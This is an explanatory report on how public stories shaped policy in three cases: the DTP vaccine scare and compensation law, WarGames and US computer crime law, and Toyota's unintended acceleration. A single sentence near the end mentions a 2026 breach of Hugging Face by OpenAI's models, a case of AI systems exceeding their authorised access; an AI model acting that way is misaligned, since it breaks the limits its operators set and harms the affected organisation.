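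Liability Risk and Insurance's *Multivaccine risk* summarises a 2001 study of 680,000 children that found no long-term harm. At the British rate, however, 680,000 injections would be expected to cause only about two cases of lasting damage, which the study could easily have missed.

Genetic researchers instead looked for another cause in individual patients. Berkovic, Harkin and colleagues (2006), in *De-novo mutations of the sodium channel gene SCN1A in alleged vaccine encephalopathy*, began by noticing that many supposed cases of vaccine damage resembled a severe childhood epilepsy now called Dravet syndrome, which begins in the first year of life in healthy babies and then impairs their development. Most patients with the syndrome have a mutation in SCN1A, a gene for a protein channel that lets sodium into nerve cells and so helps control their firing.

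The researchers began with 96 patients, mostly from Australia and New Zealand, whose seizures and brain disorder had started in their first year without a known cause. For 14 of them, somebody had previously blamed a vaccine, and medical records confirmed that the first seizure came within 72 hours of an injection. All 14 injections had included pertussis vaccine. The team then examined each patient's SCN1A gene and, when it found a mutation, tested the parents if possible.

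It found mutations in 11 of the 14 patients. All eight with typical Dravet syndrome had one, as did three of the four with a borderline form, but the two with a different epilepsy did not. In the nine cases where the researchers could test both parents, neither parent carried the mutation, so it had arisen in an egg or sperm cell or very early in the embryo, months before any vaccination. The families had no history of epilepsy among their relatives and so had little reason to suspect a genetic cause, which explains why they had been so sure the vaccine was to blame.

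The study covered only fourteen patients, left three of them unexplained, and cannot show how many of the children in the 1980s lawsuits had the same disorder. Even in children with a mutation, the vaccine might still have set off the first seizure. A later study by some of the same researchers concluded that vaccination might bring on the syndrome earlier in children who were going to develop it anyway, but found no evidence that the vaccine changed the outcome, according to Left Brain Right Brain's *Alleged Cases of Vaccine Encephalopathy Rediagnosed Years Later as Dravet Syndrome* (2011).

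That conclusion may reconcile the genetic evidence with part of the British result. If an injection brings a child's first seizure forward from August to June, researchers will count an extra case in the week after vaccination, though the total number of sick children stays the same. The British study could therefore have measured a real rise in risk during that week even if the vaccine caused no lasting damage.

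### Which parts of the Act needed the vaccine to be guilty

The genetic test did not exist when President Reagan signed the Act in November 1986. The Pink Sheet reported that he agreed unpredictable liability had driven manufacturers out of the market, but objected to having courts award the compensation and expected them to keep making large awards. Congress had passed the Act without funding, so the scheme could not start until a later law funded it.

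Britain had run a vaccine injury payment scheme since 1979, and American advisers had argued for one on grounds that did not depend on the film. In *Vaccine Injury Compensation and Liability Remedies*, a National Academies committee concluded that existing vaccines would inevitably cause a small number of severe reactions even when made correctly. If society asks every family to accept that small risk for the common good, it is fair to look after the few children who are hurt.

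Under the Act, a family files a petition against the government instead of suing the manufacturer. The family does not have to show that anyone was at fault or that the vaccine was defective. A table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If a child develops a listed injury within that period, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. A family with an unlisted injury can still win by proving causation. Compensation comes from a tax on each dose, now 75 cents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

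This arrangement would have been useful even if DTP had never damaged anyone's brain. The table also covered severe allergic reactions, and paralysis from the live oral polio vaccine. Limiting lawsuits helped protect the vaccine supply whether or not the lawsuits had merit. Families still use the scheme, and filed 1,301 petitions for all covered vaccines in fiscal year 2025.

For pertussis vaccine, the Act's original table listed encephalopathy that began within three days, as the text reprinted in the Institute of Medicine's *Priorities for the National Vaccine Plan* (2010) shows. If a court could not determine what had caused the encephalopathy, the Act required it to treat the condition as a listed injury. A child with an SCN1A mutation whose symptoms fitted that description could therefore have qualified in 1989, when no doctor could have identified the mutation as the cause. Some of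 the scheme's payments thus depended on the popular account, although the scheme as a whole did not. These payments went to families who badly needed help, but they may also have looked like official confirmation that the vaccine was to blame.

Congress did make such errors easier to correct by letting the health secretary change the table by regulation after public comment, but a secretary could also use that power to introduce an error. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted press speculation that the secretary might add autism to the table.

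The Act's reporting rules depended even less on the film being right. Doctors and nurses had to record the date, manufacturer and lot number of every covered vaccine they gave, and they and the manufacturers had to report listed injuries that followed. Such reports can reveal a contaminated batch or an unexpected side effect before anyone understands the cause, which is also a reason to have reporting systems for AI incidents. They cannot establish causation on their own, because an illness that follows vaccination by chance produces the same report as one the vaccine caused. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare how often the illness occurs in recently vaccinated children and in other children.

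A drawback of the limits on lawsuits was that families could not use the courts to press manufacturers for safer vaccine designs. This became clear in the case of Hannah Bruesewitz, who began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP injection in April 1992. After the compensation scheme rejected her petition, her parents sued the manufacturer, claiming that its vaccine was badly designed. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Act barred all such claims. The Act had given the task of pressing for safer vaccines to the health secretary, who had to promote childhood vaccines with "fewer and less serious adverse reactions".

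### The replacement vaccine

The older pertussis vaccine contained whole killed bacteria, while its acellular replacement contains only selected proteins from them. According to Winter and colleagues, American health officials recommended the acellular vaccine for the fourth and fifth doses in 1992 and for all five in 1997 because of safety concerns about the whole-cell version. The acellular vaccine causes fewer reactions, but its protection fades faster.

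Klein, Bartlett and colleagues (2012) measured how the vaccine's protection faded in children aged 4 to 12. They compared 277 children who tested positive for whooping cough with 3,318 who tested negative and with 6,086 matched controls. In the comparison with children who tested negative, the odds of catching the disease rose by an average of 42% each year after the fifth dose, or nearly sixfold over five years. If the vaccine prevented 95% of cases at first, it would prevent about 71% five years later.

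This study followed only the acellular vaccine, so it does not show on its own that the older vaccine was better. The review *Whole-Cell and Acellular Pertussis Vaccines* describes another study, which compared the two among teenagers during the 2010–2011 outbreak. Teenagers who had received four acellular doses as small children had 5.63 times the odds of testing positive compared with those who had received four whole-cell doses. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.55 to 12.46, but even the lower end is a substantial difference.

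California's 2010 whooping cough epidemic was the state's largest in more than 60 years. The state health department counted 9,154 cases, 809 hospitalizations and ten deaths, according to Infection Control Today. Apart from infants, ten-year-olds had the highest rate of disease. When the disease surged again in 2014, the peak had moved to ages 14 to 16. Children born since 1997 had received only acellular vaccine, and in both epidemics the peak was among the older of these children. One would expect this pattern if their protection was wearing off.

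Other causes contributed. *Whooping Cough Outbreak Fueled by Vaccination Refusals* (ABC News, 2013) reports on a study that linked the 2010 outbreak to clusters of children whose parents had refused vaccination. Protection from the older vaccine also faded. *Pertussis Prevention* describes a 1962 outbreak in Michigan in which people were more likely to fall ill the longer it had been since their last dose. Estimates of how long protection from the acellular vaccine lasts vary widely. *Pertussis—A Re-Emerging Threat Despite Immunization* cites one study that found less than 9% protection after four years and another that found about 65% after five.

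All ten who died were infants under three months old, too young to have completed a course of either vaccine. A longer-lasting vaccine could have helped them only indirectly, by making older children less likely to infect them, and nobody can say how many of the ten it would have saved. The acellular vaccine still prevents many cases. California had 24.6 reported cases per 100,000 people in the 2010 epidemic, compared with about 157 per 100,000 in the United States in the years just before vaccination.

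### Whether fevers justified the change

Supporters of the acellular vaccine can reply that the older one did have worse side effects. The 2001 study of 680,000 children found that DTP made a seizure on the day of vaccination five times as likely. Parents whose babies had convulsed after a shot had good reason to want a gentler vaccine, even though the researchers found no lasting harm.

The change therefore has to be judged separately for each harm. It was misdirected as a response to the brain damage in the film, to the extent that those cases were like the ones Berkovic and colleagues examined. Children with SCN1A mutations would have developed epilepsy even with an acellular vaccine or no vaccine, though perhaps a little later. The change was well aimed as a response to fevers and brief seizures, but it shortened protection against a disease that can kill.

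A better argument for the change is that a vaccine protects nobody if parents refuse it. Suppose that, averaged over childhood, the older vaccine prevented 90% of cases in those who received it and the newer one prevents 70%. If 80% of children receive the newer vaccine, it prevents 56% of the cases that would otherwise occur, ignoring the protection vaccinated children give to others. About 62% of children would have to receive the older vaccine to prevent as many cases. At 31% uptake, as in Britain in 1978, it would prevent only 28%.

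On these assumptions, officials who knew that the brain damage theory was wrong could still have chosen the acellular vaccine because so many parents believed the theory. That choice would depend on how long the fear was likely to last. Uptake in Britain fell that low during the scare, and parents might have returned to the older vaccine once they had better information about its risks.

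## WarGames, the 414s and the US computer crime law

Unlike *Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary about real children, *WarGames* was fiction. It opened in American cinemas on June 3, 1983. Its teenage hero uses his home computer to dial one telephone number after another until other computers answer. He gets into a military supercomputer, mistakes its war simulation for a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war.

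That summer, real teenagers in Milwaukee broke into dozens of computers, according to the Associated Press (2015). They called themselves the 414s, after the local area code. Their targets included Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

Congress passed the first federal computer crime statute in 1984 and a broader one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in 1986. Members of Congress had been proposing such laws since 1977, but a popular story credits the film *WarGames*. Pressman (2020), in *Game over for the 'Wargames' hacking law?*, calls the law's origin "simple yet absurd" and says that President Reagan watched the film and got scared. The film had a clearer influence on a separate presidential order about protecting government computers.

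### One story at the hearings

On September 26, 1983, a House subcommittee chaired by Dan Glickman of Kansas began three days of hearings on computer security, in a room crowded with reporters and television cameras. According to Kalat's *Nervous System*, the 414s were the immediate reason for the hearings. The subcommittee showed a clip from *WarGames*, and its first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s. Patrick himself linked the group to the film, testifying that the intruders had created their own account at Los Alamos and named it "Joshua", after the film's access code. When a congressman asked when he had first questioned the ethics of his actions, he answered, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." Someone watching the hearing could have concluded that only luck had kept the 414s from starting a war.

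The film also appears in the House Judiciary Committee's 1984 report on the first computer crime bill. In a passage quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2020), a digital rights group, the report calls the film a "realistic representation of the automatic dialing and access capabilities of the personal computer". The committee was apparently repeating the words of a representative of Telenet, a commercial data network. The foundation calls the statement incorrect, but it covers only dialling and access, not the part of the plot in which the machine almost launches missiles. On dialling and access it was not far off, since Patrick had used his family's computer to enter systems across the country.

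### How the 414s got in

Glickman's subcommittee published its findings in April 1984, six months before Congress passed the first statute. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) gives a technical account very different from the film's. Computer makers shipped their machines with standard passwords and printed them in the manuals, so many computers had the same ones. At Los Alamos, nobody had changed the password that Digital Equipment Corporation had supplied. Jimmy McClary, who ran operational security there, called this "disappointing". Patrick told the subcommittee that breaking in would have been virtually impossible without a known password, and that preventing most intrusions took common sense rather than million-dollar security.

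The arithmetic supports him. A random six-letter password has 26⁶, or about 309 million, possibilities, so a computer trying one every second would need almost ten years to try them all. At the time, most systems allowed unlimited guesses. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a leading expert on computer security, suggested disconnecting callers after three or five failures. If redialling took half a minute, a limit of three guesses per call would stretch the same search to more than a century. But such a limit does not stop an intruder whose first guess is the right password, taken from the manual.

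The 414s seem to have done little damage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) acknowledges that "no financial losses were at stake" at Sloan-Kettering. The committee was worried because the intruders had gained access to the radiation treatment records of 6,000 patients and could have altered the doses. That makes the hospital break-in a near miss, and a more plausible way for hackers to cause a death than anything in *WarGames*.

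The subcommittee also thought the public was worried about the wrong people. It found that, although the media concentrated on hackers, the greatest threat came from staff authorised to use the computers. Donn Parker, a researcher who had collected about 1,100 cases of computer crime, listed a $21.3 million bank embezzlement and a $67 million inventory fraud among the largest. Similarly, GAO's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1978 (S. 1766)* (1978) had reported that about 62% of computer crimes against the government involved fraudulent input, such as a clerk entering a false claim, and that internal controls were inadequate.

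These figures came from cases that someone happened to discover, and Parker warned that no valid statistics existed on the size of the problem. The subcommittee thought this lack of data contributed to misunderstanding and recommended uniform standards for reporting computer crime.

### Punishing the intruder

The nine sets of recommendations at the front of the subcommittee's report include a national commission, better training, certified security products and closer vetting of staff, but no new criminal offence. The Judiciary Committees, which write criminal law, took a different approach.

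The 1984 statute was narrow. It made it a felony to obtain classified information by entering a computer without authorisation, and a misdemeanour to obtain financial or credit records that way or to trespass in a government computer. It was partly meant to close a gap in jurisdiction. The House Judiciary Committee cited a man who had tapped into a former employer's computer and stolen software. Federal prosecutors could charge him only because two of his fifty calls had crossed a state line. The new law removed the need for an interstate call, according to Podgor's *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*.

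The statute did not fit the 414s well. Its three offences did not cover hospital records. Even for government computers, the Justice Department feared that prosecutors might have to prove that an intruder had used, modified, destroyed or disclosed information, so someone who merely looked around might escape. In 1986 Congress made simple trespass in a federal computer an offence. It also outlawed trafficking in passwords, and tampering with medical records that endangered a patient's care. It changed the required state of mind from "knowingly" to "intentionally", to protect people who stumbled into the wrong file. (Intent is harder to establish when the intruder is an AI agent, the subject of a bill in 2026.)

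Criminal penalties could have discouraged the people who tried the password at Los Alamos, but could not have changed the password. Patrick's answer about the FBI suggests that he had not thought seriously about being caught, so a well-publicised law might have made him hesitate. But Parker reported that hackers commonly advised one another to hack before they were old enough to be prosecuted as adults. Teenagers who followed that advice already knew about the penalties and had found a way to avoid them. The ban on trafficking in passwords was aimed more specifically at the exchange of access codes, which the 414s had found on hackers' electronic bulletin boards.

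The criminal statutes narrowly pass the test for misdirected rules. They could have deterred some similar intrusions, but they did not address the main weakness, and the FBI had found the 414s without them. A participant in a discussion published by the National Academies said that the 1986 act seldom applied in real cases and that prosecutors often relied on older laws such as the wire fraud statute.

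The senators who wrote the 1986 act understood this. They cited an American Bar Association survey in which more than half of the 283 organisations that replied had been victims of computer crime. The association had approached about 1,000 organisations, and victims may have been more inclined to answer. The respondents wanted a federal statute, but they thought businesses would prevent more crime by protecting themselves better than a statute would, and the senators strongly agreed. The Judiciary Committee saw punishment as a supplement to better security and as a way to correct the popular idea that hacking was a glamorous, harmless prank.

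The senators also deliberately went easier on insiders. The new trespass offence did not apply to federal employees who looked at files in their own department that they were not supposed to see. The senators thought workplace discipline suited such cases better, and they wanted to avoid prosecuting whistleblowers. These were good reasons, but the offence therefore did not cover much of the group that the House subcommittee had called the greatest threat. Insiders who stole or committed fraud could still be prosecuted under other laws.

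### Securing the computer

The film's influence is easier to trace in the White House. On June 8, 1983, five days after *WarGames* opened, Reagan described its plot to officials and members of Congress and asked, "Could something like this really happen?", according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*. A week later he was told that the problem was much worse than he thought.

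The officials who advised Reagan had stronger evidence of the threat than the film. Kaplan (2016) explains that Donald Latham, a Pentagon official, knew that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese systems. Those countries could someday do the same to the United States. Ware had been among the first to reach that conclusion years earlier, but Reagan's interest in the film brought it to senior policymakers for the first time.

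Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on September 17, 1984, fifteen months after his question. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) quotes the directive's call for "a comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's telecommunications and computers. A fictional attack had prompted the directive, but it dealt with insecure systems, which had been the real problem at Los Alamos.

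The directive gave the NSA authority over government computers that held sensitive but unclassified information, and many in Congress, led by Jack Brooks of Texas, did not want a military intelligence agency to have that power. The resulting law, described in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, made a civilian standards agency, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, responsible for unclassified, non-military systems and limited the NSA to technical assistance with those systems. The bill also provided for government-wide security and for training the people who ran or used federal computers, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). Reagan signed it on January 8, 1988.

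The two responses acted on different links in the intrusions:

| Link in the 414s' intrusions | Criminal statutes of 1984 and 1986 | Computer Security Act of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory password still in use | No direct effect | Standards and training could correct it on federal computers |
| Unlimited guesses at a password | No direct effect | Standards could set a limit on federal computers |
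| Hackers exchange access codes | Made trafficking in passwords a crime in 1986 | No effect on the exchange, but changed passwords make old codes useless |
| Teenagers see little risk in trying | Some deterrence, probably weaker for minors | None |

The Computer Security Act was better targeted, but it covered only federal systems, so it could not have protected Sloan-Kettering. It also depended on agencies following the standards. The 414s logged in to Los Alamos with a password from a manual even though the lab already had a division for operational security. Glickman's subcommittee had also found that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, had failed to supervise the risk assessments its own procedures required.

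### Whether the film caused the law

Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a federal computer crime bill, S. 1766, in June 1977, six years before *WarGames*. Taber, a critic of a later version, records that it never got out of committee and that an almost identical bill followed. In 1978 Florida passed the first state computer crime law, and nine states soon did the same. Bill Nelson, who wrote the Florida law, then pursued a federal bill in Congress, where it stalled repeatedly. According to another instalment of Kalat's *Nervous System*, much of the federal bill's language later became law. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on Nelson's bill in September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened.

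The 1984 statute was therefore largely an existing proposal, so the film cannot have given Congress the idea, though it may have helped the idea pass. The *Federal Computer Legislation Status Report* attributes six years of failure to disputes over wording, disagreements among legislators and lawyers, the administration's wish to limit bureaucracy, and a lack of hard data. It adds that press reports of hacking were increasing interest in Congress and among the public. The White House (1983) noted in an October memo that the FBI still had no accurate statistics on computer crime, though the bureau generally supported the pending bills. According to the Los Alamos summary *Attacks on computers*, House members introduced six computer crime bills in 1983.

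Public attention had changed more than the evidence, which supports the view that *WarGames* and the 414s opened a policy window. Their effects are hard to separate because reporters and legislators so often discussed them together. The 414s probably mattered more to the statute, since they prompted Glickman's hearings and appear in the Senate's case for the 1986 act. In Kaplan's account, Reagan's question about the film led to NSDD-145, although New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* also credits the question with the anti-hacking law.

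A federal law would probably have come without either WarGames or the 414s. The Senate committee estimated that the country had 5,000 desktop computers in 1978 and nearly 5 million by 1986, and the Justice Department was preparing its own bill. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, wrote a memo about that bill in April 1984. The memo, *Computer Crime Legislation H.R. 5112* (Roberts, 1984), gives the bill's title as the "Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1984", almost the same name as Ribicoff's earlier bill.

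### What "without authorization" came to mean

Neither the 1984 statute nor the 1986 act defined access "without authorization". The omission is easy to overlook in the case of the 414s, because a stranger who logs in with a password from a manual plainly has no permission. The House Judiciary Committee compared the offence to breaking and entering, but an employee with a valid account is already allowed in, so the law has to define which of that employee's actions count as breaking in.

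*Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2020) distinguishes two views of what the law prohibits. On the code-based view, people break the law when they get around a technical barrier, such as by guessing someone else's password. On the contract-based view, they also break it when they ignore a written rule, such as an employer's policy or a website's terms of service. Congress defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that one is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Kerr calls this definition circular, since being entitled to something means being authorised to have it.

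The missing definition did limited harm while the law covered few computers and few kinds of information, but Congress then widened the law several times. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1996* (1996) accompanied a bill that extended the ban on obtaining information well beyond financial and government records. By 2020 courts applied the law to any computer connected to the internet. Kerr pointed out that Facebook required accurate personal information and that he had jokingly listed his home as Sealand, an old anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea, which would be a federal crime if written rules determined authorisation.

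Prosecutors had already used the contract-based view in 2008, when they tried Lori Drew over a hoax on the social network MySpace that targeted a girl who later killed herself. They argued that breaking the site's terms of service made the access criminal. The judge rejected this argument in 2009 because it would have made the law far too broad.

The question reached the Supreme Court through the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia. In an FBI sting, he took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, but only for police work, so he abused his position without breaking into anything. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, and he received an 18-month sentence.

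In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court ruled in his favour, holding that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as certain files or databases. If they are allowed to obtain the information, using it for a forbidden purpose does not exceed that access. The narrower reading still covers outsiders like the 414s, who had no right to be in the systems. The Court did not decide whether a written rule can put a file off limits or only a technical barrier can.

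## Toyota's unintended acceleration and the search for a software fault

In August 2009 a Lexus dealer near San Diego lent a customer an ES350 sedan with a rubber floor mat meant for a larger model. On August 28 the mat trapped the accelerator pedal at full throttle. Someone in the car called emergency services to say that the accelerator was stuck and "there's no brakes". The car reached more than 100 miles an hour before it crashed, killing all four members of the family inside.

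Investigators readily traced this crash to the floor mat. They found the pedal melted onto it, and another customer had complained three days earlier that the mat in the same car had trapped the pedal. Yet by early 2010 many Americans believed that hidden electronic faults were making Toyotas speed up by themselves (Lexus is Toyota's luxury brand). Government engineers spent ten months looking for such a fault and found none. But a software expert who later studied Toyota's code for a lawsuit called it defective, and a jury found against the company, so the technical account in this case is itself disputed.

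### From floor mats to electronics

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, had investigated pedals trapped by floor mats in 2007. Toyota then recalled 55,000 mats but no cars. After the San Diego crash, the agency decided that new mats were not enough, because the shape of Toyota's pedals made trapping more likely. According to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles in October 2009 to reshape or replace the pedals, and another 1.1 million in January 2010. That January it also recalled 2.3 million vehicles, many of them already covered by the earlier recalls, because friction inside the pedal could make it stick partly pressed.

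Both defects were mechanical, but people came to suspect the electronics. In older Camrys a cable ran from the pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. From the 2002 model on, sensors measured the pedal's position and a computer opened the throttle. Congressional committees held seven hearings in four months, and several witnesses blamed an electronic defect. David Gilbert of Southern Illinois University described making Toyotas accelerate by introducing faults into their circuits. Other witnesses doubted that NHTSA had the expertise to find an electronic defect.

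The rise in complaints after the October 2009 recall was weaker evidence of a software fault than it seemed. Between 2000 and the recall, NHTSA had received 11 complaints about fatal crashes that might involve unintended acceleration in Toyotas. By the end of 2010 it had 75, covering 93 deaths. But many of the newly reported crashes were years old, and 22 of the 75 complaints concerned vehicles without electronic throttles. NHTSA traced only one of the 75, the San Diego crash, to a problem in the vehicle.

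Publicity had increased the number of complaints before, in a way that resembles an availability cascade. When NHTSA opened an investigation of Toyota's electronic throttles in 2004, complaints surged, even about models without electronic throttles. The agency found no fault, but four later petitions cited the large number of complaints as a reason to investigate again, and news coverage of those petitions brought in more complaints.

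### What NASA looked for

At Congress's request, NHTSA enlisted NASA engineers in March 2010. They concentrated on the 2005 Camry. Its accelerator pedal had two sensors, and if their signals disagreed, the computer was supposed to record a fault code and restrict the throttle. The engineers therefore looked for failures that could open the throttle wide without triggering either response.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) identifies two possible causes of unintended acceleration. Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a driver pressing the pedal, or the software in the main processor could malfunction without the monitoring system detecting it.

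To investigate the first, the engineers dissected a faulty pedal from a car whose owner had complained. A tin whisker, a tiny metal filament that can grow from tin-plated surfaces, had partly short-circuited the pedal's two sensors. A fault like this could make the car jerk forward, but the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal. The dangerous version also required a second fault, with the electrical resistances of both faults in a precise range. Faults outside that range would be far more common and would leave error codes. If the dangerous combination was occurring on the road, repair records should have contained many of these near misses, but they did not.

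To test the second possibility, the team ran several automated tools over more than 280,000 lines of code and found no way for the software to cause a runaway throttle. The team also exposed six cars, bought from owners who had complained, to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the wide throttle openings that drivers had described, but added that its failure to find proof "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood ruled out an electronic cause without this caveat. IEEE Spectrum quoted him as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period."

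### The wrong pedal

NHTSA's own evidence pointed to driver error. In 2010 its staff inspected 58 crashed vehicles, looking for event data recorders, which store information such as speed and braking from the last seconds before a crash. Forty of the crashes involved unintended acceleration and had usable recordings. A floor mat had caused one, and the agency attributed the other 39 to drivers who pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake, or pressed both pedals. In 29 of those 39, the recorder showed no braking.

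A double sensor fault would look like a pressed accelerator in such a recording, but it would not hide a pressed brake, because the brake has its own switch. The small number of crashes inspected is a more serious limitation. If electronic faults caused one in ten crashes of this kind, the chance of finding none among 40 would be about 1.5%. If they caused one in a hundred, that chance would be about 67%. The inspections are therefore good evidence against a common electronic fault but weak evidence against a rare one.

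Complaints about older cars support the same conclusion. Camrys from 1998 to 2001 had mechanical throttles, so throttle software cannot explain their crashes. In complaints about these cars, 75% of the crashes began at low speed when the driver was braking or apparently meant to. The figure for the first Camrys with electronic throttles was 85%.

Still, the electronics may have contributed without malfunctioning. NHTSA found that the 2002 Camry's accelerator and brake took somewhat similar effort to press, which could make it harder for drivers to tell the pedals apart by feel. The engine also responded faster than it would with a cable throttle. People who suspected the new throttle because complaints were most frequent for these Camrys could have been right that it contributed, even if they were wrong that it malfunctioned.

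NHTSA attributed the long, high-speed incidents to trapped accelerator pedals, not pedal errors. Brakes can normally overcome the engine even at full throttle. But they rely on engine vacuum for extra force, and a driver who pumps them with the throttle open soon uses up that vacuum. Long braking at high speed also overheats the brakes. This explains how a family could report having no brakes in a car whose brakes had not been defective.

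NASA wrote that nobody could accurately estimate from the available data how often drivers' pedal errors had caused the incidents. The car-buying site Edmunds nevertheless credits NASA with NHTSA's conclusion that human error was the most likely explanation.

### Bookout v. Toyota

In 2007 a 2005 Camry driven by Jean Bookout crashed in Oklahoma, seriously injuring her and killing her passenger. Six years later a jury held Toyota liable. The jury awarded $3 million and found "reckless disregard", but had not yet set punitive damages when Toyota settled, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of NHTSA. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota faces the wrath of a jury* (2013) reported that the company settled before sunrise the morning after the verdict.

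Two weeks earlier, Toyota had won a similar trial in Los Angeles, where the jury instead awarded $10 million against another defendant, according to Bowman and Brooke's *Landmark Trial for Toyota Concludes* (2013). The Oklahoma jury heard new testimony, from the software engineer Michael Barr. Barr explained in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that lawyers suing Toyota had hired him. His team had access to Toyota's source code for about 18 months.

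Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony, describes a program of 24 tasks that were all meant to keep running. One of them, which he called Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and ran all five safety modes that NASA had described. If an error in the computer's memory stopped this task, the throttle could stay open whatever the driver did with the accelerator. In one test, the car sped up for 30 seconds and no safety mode acted. If the driver's foot was on the brake when the task stopped, the driver had to lift it completely before a backup would cut in, which few frightened people would do.

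Barr also testified that NASA had worked from false information. NASA had been led to believe that the main processor's memory could detect and correct its own errors, but it could not. Toyota had told NASA that the program used 41% of an area of memory called the stack. Barr calculated up to 94%, not counting a programming technique that could make the stack overflow and corrupt other data. NASA reported unrestricted access to the source code, but according to Barr it never received the code for the chip that monitored the main processor. The failure he described was essentially the second possibility NASA had considered, and its engineers had found no way it could occur.

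This is serious evidence, even though it came from one side's paid expert. It indicates that the car could accelerate out of control if the task stopped, but not how often the task stopped on ordinary roads. Barr could not say for certain which defect had acted in Bookout's car, partly because restarting the engine cleared the traces. He thought a software failure was more likely than not because an eyewitness had described an alert driver using the brakes, the car had travelled farther than it should have with a closed throttle, and inspectors had found no mechanical fault or sign of a trapped pedal. The recorder in a 2005 Camry stored nothing from before a crash, so nobody could check which pedals the driver had pressed, as NHTSA had done in newer cars.

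Safety engineers disagreed about the case. In a mailing-list discussion after the verdict, one participant suggested that reports of unintended acceleration followed the pattern of a concern that spreads from person to person. Ladkin (2013) replied in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* that Bookout had crashed about two years before most of the Toyota reports. This timing is a good argument against the idea that publicity produced her account, but it doesn't rule out pedal error, because drivers made that mistake long before 2009.

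NASA and the jury could both have been right, because NASA considered whether electronics were likely to explain the large body of complaints, while the jury considered one car. NASA estimated about one report of unintended acceleration per 100,000 vehicles a year. A software fault that caused a small share of these reports would be very hard to catch by testing six cars. The evidence best supports the view that pedal errors caused most of the low-speed crashes and floor mats caused the worst high-speed ones, with software as a possible cause of a few. Nobody has established how many crashes software caused, if any, or whether Bookout's was one of them.

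### What Toyota concealed

In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a federal criminal investigation. The company admitted misleading customers about trapped pedals and sticking pedals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*. Both problems were mechanical, so the settlement did not confirm the theory of an electronic defect, although people could easily think it did.

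Toyota had assured the public in late 2009 that its first recall addressed the "root cause" of unintended acceleration, although it knew that the Corolla, which it had not recalled, was among the worst models for pedal trapping. According to the department's *Statement of Facts*, a fully pressed Corolla pedal had no clearance from the floor. Toyota had also started redesigning the sticking pedals for the American market, then cancelled the change by word of mouth so that NHTSA would not learn of the problem.

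After the 2007 investigation, Toyota's engineers set a minimum clearance of 10 millimetres between pedal and floor, but the company applied it only to fully redesigned models. The ES350 that crashed near San Diego did not meet it. People who thought Toyota was hiding a deadly defect were therefore correct, though they misidentified it.

### Choosing safeguards without knowing the cause

Well-informed people disagreed about the technical explanation, as they later did about the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. One therefore has to check each safeguard against every plausible cause.

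| Safeguard | Trapped or sticking pedal | Driver presses the wrong pedal | Software holds the throttle open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned pedals and mats | Prevents it | Little effect, unless the new layout also makes the pedals easier to tell apart | None |
| Brake override | Cuts engine power when the driver brakes | None if the driver never touches the brake | Cuts power if the override still works when the throttle software fails |
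| Simple emergency shut-off | Lets the driver stop the engine | Little, since most such crashes take seconds | Lets the driver stop the engine |
| Event data recorder | Helps investigators identify it | Helps investigators identify it | Shows that the driver braked, but not what the software did |

Brake override returns the engine to idle when the driver presses both pedals. NASA called it a broad defence against electronic, software and mechanical failures. The car in the San Diego crash did not have it, and Toyota added it to some models in the recalls. But Barr's testimony suggests that an override running inside Task X would fail if that task stopped. He proposed putting the check in the separate monitoring chip, which already received the necessary signals, and said this would add no cost per car.

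Brake override would do little about the most common crashes. Of the 40 crashes NHTSA analysed, it could have cut engine power in the one involving a floor mat and perhaps in the one where the driver apparently pressed both pedals. In most of the others, the driver braked too late or not at all.

Congress considered several of these measures in the Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 2010. The bill called for brake override and event data recorders, new standards for pedals, keyless ignitions and electronics, and larger fines. Committees in both chambers approved versions, but neither chamber passed one, and the bill lapsed in January 2011, five weeks before NASA's results came out. Of its main vehicle requirements, only the electronics standard depended much on the theory of an electronic defect, so legislators could reasonably have passed the others without waiting for NASA.

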